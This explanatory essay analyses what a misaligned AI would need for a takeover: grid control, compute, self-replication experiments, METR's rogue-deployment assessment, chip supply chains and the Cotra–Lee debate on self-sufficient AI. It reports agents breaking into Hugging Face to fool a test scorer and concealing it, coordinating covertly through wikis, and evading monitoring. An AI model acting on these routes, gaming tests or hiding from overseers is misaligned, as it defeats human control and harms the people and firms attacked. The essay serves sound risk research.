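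Competition could also make it risky to take back control from AI. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already have to rely on AI to find and fix vulnerabilities because AI can discover so many of them. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. This forecast is much less certain than the claim about software. If it is right, a government that distrusted its AI might still not dare to switch it off.

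#### Take it

An AI could obtain a finished resource through theft, force or threats. It then wouldn't matter how long the owner took to build the resource, how much harder it would be for a newcomer to start building one, or whether anyone understands why it works.

A resource's dependence on other people and firms still makes it much harder to exploit after a seizure. Someone who seizes a chip plant also needs its engineers and suppliers, many of whom would refuse to help, and the plant would soon deteriorate without them. Theft can also destroy what makes a resource valuable. A thief who copies a bank's files doesn't gain its customers' trust, and may destroy it. Good security and credible punishment usually protect an owner against seizure or theft better than the difficulty of copying does.

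#### Do without it

An AI could substitute another resource for the one it cannot copy, as Canon did with research skill when it competed with Xerox. The AI would then no longer be held back by the five properties that make the original hard to copy, though the same properties may make the substitute hard to copy too. An AI might also choose a plan that needs fewer resources. How much superior intelligence would help it find such plans is a separate question.

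### An example: a national electricity grid

Suppose a misaligned AI aims to control a country's electricity grid, including the power stations, transmission lines, and the control rooms that keep supply equal to demand. The times below are rough guesses for comparing the routes and don't come from any study.

Building a second grid might take 20 to 40 years. Landowners, planning authorities and regulators would have to consent, equipment makers and construction workers would have to cooperate, and customers would have to switch. AI could speed up some of the planning, but people would still have to put up the pylons. Rod Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections.

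Buying the existing grid might take two to five years, if the sale were allowed at all. The shareholders, or ministers if the state owned the grid, would have to agree to sell, and regulators and national-security officials would have to approve the sale. The AI would also need a person or company to act as the buyer. After the sale, regulators could still tell the new owner how to run the grid.

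An AI acting through the present operators might take months to gain control of a small part of the grid, and perhaps two to ten years to control most of its daily running. It would need utility managers to consent, control-room staff to accept its role, and regulators not to object. Utilities have already begun to delegate some tasks to AI. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first.

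None of these tasks gives an AI control of a grid. Tools that advise operators in real time would come closer, and *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding some. Operators who can reject the advice still have control, but they have much less if they have followed it every day for five years and no longer know how to check it.

Wilden reports that utilities are holding back from wider use partly because they can't audit some of the results. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. They therefore might not notice if a system they had already installed was misbehaving. New York's regulators will require utilities to report on their AI use twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The regulators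 see new risks to critical infrastructure, Robert Walton reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

An AI that tried to seize the power grid by breaking into its control systems might need days or months, and might well fail. It would need nobody's consent at the start, but to keep the grid running it would need control-room staff, repair crews and fuel suppliers to go on working. Without their cooperation, it might keep control for only a few hours or days. It would also have to stop the police or the army from retaking the sites.

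Whether the AI could do without the grid depends on why it wanted the grid. If it needed electricity for its own computers, it might get private generators or solar panels running in one to three years, provided that equipment sellers, a landowner and local officials agreed. If it only wanted to stop people from cutting off its electricity, a data centre's backup generators might be enough until their fuel ran out. But if it wanted control over everyone who uses electricity, a private supply wouldn't help.

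Acting through the grid's operators looks like the most dangerous of these routes to lasting control. It is faster than building a grid, requires less official approval than buying one, and, unlike a break-in, keeps the staff working.

### Controlling and disabling

Controlling a grid is much harder than disabling it, because control requires many things to keep working at once. Suppose a system has ten essential parts, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of gaining control of each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The chance of getting at least one, which might be enough to stop the system, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real difference is smaller, because engineers build in spare capacity so one failure won't stop everything, and because an attacker who has one part may find the next easier to get.

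A long blackout could do terrible harm, but it wouldn't by itself put an AI in charge. People might restore the power, and in the meantime the AI's own computers might have none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly separates severe disruption from permanent disempowerment, because people may be able to recover from a disaster.

Disabling a grid might still help an AI by delaying people's response to its other actions. The AI could also threaten to disable the grid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an AI might seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems. The threat would be more believable if the AI had its own power supply, because carrying it out would not shut the AI down.

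A resource that is hard to copy can still be destroyed, and the difficulty of copying it can make the damage worse. If a rival would need ten years to build a similar resource, the owner may need nearly as long to replace it. The slow construction of power stations and chip plants is therefore not purely an advantage for humans.

### The levers and their barriers

The table below lists the main levers an AI might need for a takeover. Its entries are initial judgements based on the reasoning above, and evidence about a particular lever could overturn them. Acting through the owner appears most often because it avoids waiting for construction and can keep the existing staff, suppliers and legal permissions in place.

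| Lever | Main barrier | Most likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing computing power | Owners' security and their ability to switch machines off | Act through the owner, or take it by stealing access |
| New computer chips | Construction time, scale and tacit knowledge | Buy from existing manufacturers |
| Electricity | Construction time and permits | Act through a data centre that already has a supply |
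| Factories, robots and physical labour | Supply chains that depend on one another, and tacit knowledge | Buy goods and hire people |
| Money | Identity checks, monitoring of payments and competition | Build it up through work and trading, or take it by fraud |
| Property and legal standing | Laws that don't recognise an AI as an owner | Act through a person or company |
| Trust and allies | Time, because nobody can simply buy trust | Act through people whom others already trust |
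| Public office | Elections, appointments and legal limits on power | Act through officials who rely on its advice |
| Armed force | Scale, physical security and soldiers' loyalty | Act through a military that delegates to it |

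## Access to existing computing power

Computing power is the first resource a misaligned AI needs, because the AI cannot run without it. The amount determines how many copies can run and how fast they think. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If the hardware can produce R tokens per second in total and each copy uses r, the number of copies N is:

N = R / r

Hardware that produces a million tokens per second could run 20,000 copies of an AI at 50 tokens per second each, or 2,000 copies at 500. In practice, the number of copies at the higher speed would usually be lower, because chips tend to produce fewer tokens in total when each copy runs faster. Training a new model takes far more hardware than running a finished one, so an AI trying to build a better successor would need more hardware than it needs to run copies of itself.

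Anyone can rent AI chips by the hour, so an AI with some money could get a few of them almost immediately. This makes a small number of chips a replicable resource. Getting enough chips to compete with a leading AI company is much harder.

### Renting a few chips or a whole data centre

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a Palisade Research study, gives prices for small amounts of computing power. Two H100s, a widely used AI chip, can run a mid-sized model and cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent from cloud providers. Some smaller models run on a single A100, an older chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a thousand A100s would cost about $9 million to $18 million a year.

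The largest models need many chips to run even one copy. Suppose a model has ten trillion weights that take up 10 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 16 servers, or 128 chips. At the H100 price above, this would cost about $3 million to $4.5 million a year. A successful criminal business might be able to afford that.

A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could run about 780 such installations, but renting it would cost $2 billion to $3.5 billion a year. The AI would probably have to outbid the companies already using the chips, and the provider would want to know who the customer was. If the AI had its own data centre built, it would also have to wait for new chips and electricity.

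Large amounts of computing power are also difficult to steal secretly, even for an AI that can easily break into computers. A company might not notice for weeks that someone was using eight of its chips, but if it lost the use of 100,000, its own work would stop.

### Copying a model to another machine

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether AI agents had the skills to spread across the internet. Its *RepliBench* divides the task into four parts. An agent must obtain the model's weights, run them on another computer, obtain money or computing power for more copies, and keep those copies out of human control. UK AISI wrote 20 families of tests and tried them on seven leading models, simulating services such as cloud providers where it could.

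The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. A real intruder might not get a second attempt if the first one alerted the owner.

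The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use. UK AISI expected them to improve as image generation improved, so even then the failure was weak evidence of a lasting barrier. The institute also warned that a model could pass every part separately and still be unable to do the whole job.

In 2026, Palisade tested most of the steps needed to run a model on a hacked computer, in a single sequence. It told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered queries. Many agents refused, and the table gives success rates both counting and excluding those refusals.

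| Model | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy the weights of a Qwen model, which anyone can download, because Claude's and GPT's own weights stay on their developers' computers. The 81% figure therefore doesn't measure whether Claude could steal its own weights. A misaligned AI that spread Qwen around the internet would gain helpers, but they wouldn't necessarily share its goals.

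The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and copies of it spread in sequence to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

Copies made this way can multiply quickly. If every copy tried to make another each hour and succeeded a third of the time, one copy would become about 18 after ten hours and 1,000 after a day. But success rates fell in longer chains. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second machine and 6% at the third. At a 6% success rate with hourly attempts, one copy would become about four after a day.

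Growth would also stop when the agents ran out of machines they could break into. Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of each target, and each target had one simple security flaw and none of the usual defences. Each target also had suitable chips, which few computers on the internet have. The researchers think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

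Cybersecurity specialists who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using these tools than about AI spreading by itself. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Air and colleagues agree that a rogue frontier model would face extra barriers because it would have to steal or recreate its weights and find much more hardware. They expect those barriers to weaken as smaller models improve.

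These experiments measure what agents can do when researchers tell them to do it. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as the success rate it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Computing power inside AI companies

An AI that works for its developer already runs in a data centre, so it doesn't need to break into one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes AI companies as "vast piles of compute" and therefore as attractive targets for a misaligned AI. The AI might be able to divert some of that computing power to its own purposes.

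METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

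METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what "robust" means here. The agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

As part of this work, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein found that an AI might be able to run about one copy of a frontier model without anyone noticing. On the illustrative figures above, one copy would use roughly a 780th of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre. Rein thought a rogue AI would have to take so many actions to achieve anything important that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

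Poor judgement was a major limit on the agents. They made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide their actions. Rein also listed 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were which. Access controls also limited the agents. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve any access to a model's weights, so an agent using one employee's permissions could not simply copy the weights.

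The most likely motive for taking extra computing power was to improve the agent's chances of being rewarded, since developers often give agents a fixed amount for a task and reward them for appearing to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra chips to finish a programming task may stop once the task is done, while one that wanted to take over would have a reason to keep taking more.

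The investigation depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice, and each could remove private information about itself from the report, but none had the right to approve the final version. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

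METR's conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If agents' judgement has also improved, one of the main limits METR found in the spring may already be weaker.

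METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's account from August. Neither publication is a new test of rogue deployments across several companies.

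### Break-ins at other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee in September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

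Most of these agents were trying to cheat on the test. Platformer reports that they generally attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the program that scored their work and find better ways to fool it. Painter told the senators that the agents also spent days trying to conceal the cheating.

The incident is relevant to Grace's point that many copies of one AI might have no common strategy. More than a thousand agents began to cooperate through a message board that nobody had authorised, although nearly nine in ten of all the agents did not join it. They were all taking the same test, which gave them a common goal. Agents working for different owners on different tasks might find it harder to cooperate.

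Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between July 9 and July 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The AI Incident Database records that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and saw solutions to the test before the company detected and contained them. They also entered a customer's account at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, but did not breach Modal's core platform, according to OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026).

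The agents had access to Hugging Face for several days but did not gain lasting control of it. To keep control, they would have had to keep running after Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI ended the test. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident, but TechSpot reports that their findings were limited, including on a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The later compromise may matter more for takeover, because an AI that controlled its developer's computers could interfere with attempts to switch it off.

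Other cases followed within weeks. UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations during testing. At the same time, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, OpenAI announced another case of its models hacking companies, which closely resembled several that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines three of the summer's incidents and points out that nobody had specifically authorised the models' actions against real systems.

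Willison (2026) describes a group of OpenAI agents that went unnoticed for longer. During a web research test, they found they could edit public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. The wikis let them coordinate but gave them no extra computing power.

These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get into other people's computers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The incidents are weaker evidence that agents can't keep access to the computers they enter, because most of the agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test and had little reason to stay.

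An AI intruder that did want to stay might have time to copy itself many times before it was detected, if suitable machines were within reach. In Palisade's experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

### Scattered chips and data centres

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier that would stop escaped rogue agents from multiplying. METR argues that agents could earn money, legally or through crime, and spend it on chips, which many sellers offer in many countries. The agents could then work in many separate groups, and the police would have to find every group to eliminate them. None of this clearly requires superhuman intelligence. Air and colleagues similarly argue that there is no single off switch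 for an agent that has spread to many machines.

Critics reply that an AI could multiply without becoming powerful, partly because scattered chips are a poor substitute for a data centre. The ten-trillion-weight model's 16 servers, for example, are in different cities and must work in sequence to produce each token, each passing its results to the next. If every transfer takes a twentieth of a second, the transfers alone take about 0.8 seconds per token, so each copy produces little more than one token per second. The network could still run many of these slow copies at once. Servers in the same building could pass on their results far faster.

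Training slows down even more. Suppose two groups of 16 servers train such a model together and exchange updates after every step. Each server has to send about 625 gigabytes per step, which takes more than ten minutes at one gigabyte per second. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about two years. Engineers can reduce this time by exchanging updates less often or compressing them, but a network of 32 servers would still be tiny by the standards of a leading AI company.

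The reply is much weaker for small models. A model that fits on one chip runs as well in a spare room as in a data centre, and Palisade's most successful self-replicating model was that small. If small models become capable enough to do serious harm, a rogue AI may need only scattered hardware to do it.

A rogue network would also have to keep up with AI companies. If it had 1% of a leading company's computing power, and the company's total doubled every year, the network would have about as much as the company had six or seven years earlier. Stolen models or research could close part of that gap, but companies and governments would have better AI systems to help them find the network. It would also become easier to find as it grew, since it would buy more chips, use more electricity and make more payments.

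A misaligned AI running on scattered chips would be hard to eliminate but would have little computing power. In a data centre it would have far more, but the owner could switch it off. If it could do its work there without alarming the owner, it would avoid both problems, at least for as long as the owner trusted it.

A rogue network could still matter if people decided to slow AI development. AI companies depend on employees and large buildings, which governments can find and regulate, but a hidden network could continue its research during the slowdown. It might then catch up with companies that it could never have matched otherwise.

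## Chip production, energy and physical labour

Even an AI with thousands of chips would eventually have to replace them. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on, lasts about five to seven years. An AI could rent or steal existing machines, but making new ones requires mines, factories and power stations that depend on a very large number of workers.

An AI with enough money could buy this industry's products instead of copying the industry, as long as people kept running it. Copying would matter to an AI that people refused to supply, or to one that planned to operate without people.

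### From quartz to finished processors

Wafer makers melt very pure silicon in quartz crucibles, which must also be extremely pure so that they don't contaminate the silicon. Two companies with mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the world's best quartz for this purpose. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024, but they resumed production within weeks. The shortage of good deposits is a barrier, but not an absolute one, because companies can also make synthetic quartz at a higher cost.

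Wafer makers draw molten silicon into a single large crystal and slice it into discs 30 centimetres across. Five companies make most of these wafers. A new plant takes two or three years to build, and a newcomer would also need to learn how to make wafers pure and flat enough for chips.

A lithography machine then uses light to print circuit patterns on each wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML relies on a single supplier, Zeiss, for the mirrors. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in mass production until about 2019. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell these machines to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints its finest patterns by exposing wafers several times on older machines, which is slower than using EUV and spoils more chips.

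The chip plant, or fab, repeats the printing, etching and coating in hundreds of steps, and a wafer typically spends three months or more inside. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names three companies with "2-nanometre" processes, the newest generation: Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

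AI processors also need fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in quantity. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor chips into one unit. TSMC also leads in packaging, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, believes no other company can yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest. Counterpoint Research (2026) concludes that a chipmaker's advantage now depends on supplying packaging and capacity at scale as well as on its manufacturing process.

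The lead times in this table are rough figures for experienced companies adding capacity. A newcomer would usually take longer.

| Step | Suppliers | Lead time | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Two companies supply most of it | Several years for a new mine | Few suitable deposits |
| Wafers | Five large companies | 2–3 years | Scale and tacit knowledge |
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | 1–2 years, plus the wait for a place in the queue | Exclusive equipment and tacit knowledge |
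| Fabrication | Three companies at 2 nanometres | 1.5–5 years | Scale and tacit knowledge |
| Fast memory | Three companies | 2–3 years | Scale and tacit knowledge |
| Advanced packaging | A few companies, led by TSMC | 1–2 years | Tacit knowledge and scarce capacity |
| Electricity | Many generators, but few makers of large turbines | 2–7 years | Permits, grid connections and equipment |
| Maintenance | Specialists at every site | Continuous | Tacit knowledge |

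A misaligned AI that stole a lithography machine would soon need ASML's engineers to maintain it. ASML earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion sales in the second quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrading machines that its customers already had (ASML, 2026).

### Why know-how matters more than size

Samsung has made chips for decades and has plenty of money, so it should be well placed to catch up with TSMC. Yet its yields on its most advanced chips were improving only gradually in early 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*. Yield is the share of chips that work. A common approximation is:

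yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Large AI chips are about 8 cm². If a fab averages 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of these chips work. If it averages 0.5, fewer than 2% do. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, so the better fab gets 27 working chips from each wafer and the worse fab gets one. In practice, chipmakers do better by switching off the damaged part of a chip and selling the rest.

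Engineers reduce defects by tracking down many small faults, and much of what they learn applies only to a particular machine or step. A rival with the same equipment would therefore still have to find most of the faults.

The effect on a small producer can be large. The number of wafers a fab can finish each month is limited by its EUV machines:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ EUV layers

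Suppose an AI has one EUV machine that prints one layer on 150 wafers an hour and runs 584 hours a month. If each wafer needs 20 layers, the machine can complete 4,380 wafers a month. A data centre with 100,000 processors, each made from two large chips, needs 200,000 working chips. At the better fab's yield, this takes about 7,400 wafers, or less than two months. At the worse fab's yield, it takes about 180,000 wafers, or almost three and a half years.

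An AI that wanted chips only for itself would not need to match TSMC's size, as long as it could afford to run a tiny fab at a loss. It would still need a lithography machine, a supply of wafers and memory, and people or robots who knew how to keep defects down.

Ordering the chips would be much easier. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC raised its target for 3-nanometre production to 165,000 wafers a month. An order for 7,400 wafers would be less than 5% of one month's output at that rate, although the AI would have to compete with customers who already want more than TSMC can make.

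### How fast money can expand production

The chip boom gives some evidence of the point at which extra money no longer speeds up production. ASML planned to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more, or about 85, in 2027. It was considering another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that by October the company no longer expected this to be enough. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) adds that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

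ASML's profit for the quarter had more than doubled from a year earlier, so it had good reason to expand quickly, but it may also have worried about being left with idle factories if the boom ended. An AI that cared more about making machines than about profit might take that risk and expand faster. The planned expansion of 30% a year is therefore good evidence of how fast a cautious company will grow when demand is strong, but weaker evidence of a physical limit.

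TSMC needs much more time to build a fab in Arizona than in Taiwan, partly because Taiwan already has the suppliers and experienced workers. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call, the company plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. It announced on the call that it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and start volume production there in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the call. Its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than previously planned but nearly five years after construction began.

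TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next few years. Even so, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still very large, and he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have enormous wealth and are trying to enter the industry with a project called Terafab. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC, the established leader, publicly acknowledged for the first time in October that it was in talks with the project. Wei told analysts that several kinds of cooperation were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the fab.

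This fits the idea that money can buy buildings and machines more easily than experience. It doesn't prove that Terafab couldn't learn to run a fab by itself, since TSMC has a commercial reason to insist on control. Wei also told the analysts that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

### Electricity and local opposition

Processors need electricity, and new supply can take years to arrange. In the United States, power plants that opened in the early 2020s had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Large transformers can take two to four years to arrive, and the few companies that make big gas turbines have long backlogs of orders. An AI company can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity at the data centre, but it still has to get the generators.

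Some of these delays come from rules that governments could change. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and make it easier for developers to build or buy on-site power (Ferguson, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson lists electricity among the constraints on the AI race, along with fabs, lithography machines, electricians and the finance for up to $9 trillion of investment over five years.

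Public opposition is another constraint on data centre construction. According to Data Center Watch figures that Ferguson cites, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The count includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so it doesn't show how much capacity was lost. A developer blocked in one county may build in another.

The people who objected to these data centres were not trying to stop a misaligned AI, and they would probably have objected just as much if the data centres had been for a well-behaved one. Their opposition is therefore useful against a misaligned AI that hides behind an ordinary company, but it does little about data centres that are already running.

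### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. To qualify, AI systems would have to be able to multiply indefinitely without humans, so running for a few weeks on the remaining fuel wouldn't count.

The AI systems would first have to keep their existing machines running by maintaining power lines, cooling equipment and buildings. They could then make their software more efficient to run more copies of themselves on the same chips. Those improvements would eventually run out, and further growth would require mining quartz, making wafers and chips, and building data centres and power stations. As easily obtained materials ran short, they would have to find others. They would also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and with rare events such as geomagnetic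 storms.

Capability alone isn't enough to meet this definition. Suppose an AI could repair any power station by operating robots, but people still did the repairs because nobody had bought the robots. If the people died, the AI might lose power before it could build robots to replace them. Cotra thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would probably delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate.

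### Six milestones on the way

Cotra later divided the path to automation into three stages. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines them by what would happen to a sector if the humans, or the AI systems, disappeared:

- At *adequacy*, machines can make some progress without humans, however slowly. No major sector of the economy has ever reached this stage. A farm with excellent tractors still produces nothing if nobody is allowed to work on it.
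- At *parity*, losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the humans would.
- At *supremacy*, output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already like this, since a human who helps a computer to play only gets in its way.

These invented figures show the difference, taking output with both humans and AI as 100:

| Stage | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
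| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 50 | 45 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Cotra applies three stages (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, fabs, equipment makers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more.

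Cotra expects the systems this process produces to learn new skills from far less data than today's AI needs. They could then learn to mine, build and repair. As companies installed AI and manufactured enough robots, AI production would pass through the same stages. Production adequacy roughly corresponds to a barely self-sufficient AI. Cotra argues that by production supremacy, every country would depend entirely on an automated military and AI systems could easily take over.

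How much the chip industry limits takeover depends largely on how long AI production would lag behind AI research. If the lag is short, there is only a brief period in which AI researchers far outnumber and outperform humans but still can't keep their own hardware running. If it lasts decades, people have much longer to notice a problem and respond.

### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about this lag. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years and might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

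Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching other robots. About six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small delivery robots from the company Starship were carrying lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no obvious hardware breakthrough. Self-driving cars have also taken longer than their early success suggested. Once someone has a robot that can match a human body, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

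#### Hands and brains

Cotra estimates that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is poor control software, which better AI could fix. If so, a software update might make every existing robot much more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to lift something without crushing it. Dancing and running are comparatively easy for robots. In August 2026 a humanoid robot set another record for the 100-metre sprint, but that is little evidence of whether it could replace a faulty valve.

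However, robots might not need hands as good as a human's. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, and a robot might combine several kinds of sensor too. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs, perhaps if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.

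#### Repair

Lee gives equal weight to energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot may have a battery that lasts an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. The number of robots at work depends on how long they last:

robots at work = robots made per year × average working life in years

Suppose an AI civilisation needs 10 million robots. If each one lasts ten years, factories must make 1 million a year. If each lasts a week and nobody can repair it, they must make 520 million a year. If output starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, it would reach 1 million in less than seven years and 520 million in nearly 16. So even if two forecasters agree on how clever the robots are, different assumptions about reliability could explain much of why one forecasts a decade and the other forecasts two.

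#### Tacit knowledge

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

Cotra has two answers. Companies have a financial reason to train AI on what these workers do, so the AI may already have much of the knowledge by the time it matters. Alternatively, AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

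Trial and error is slow in a chip fab because each wafer takes months to process. If an AI could learn from a mistake only after a wafer was finished, and each cycle took three months, it would get 40 cycles in ten years. It could run far more than 40 experiments by testing many wafers at once and measuring them between steps, but some faults appear only in the finished chip.

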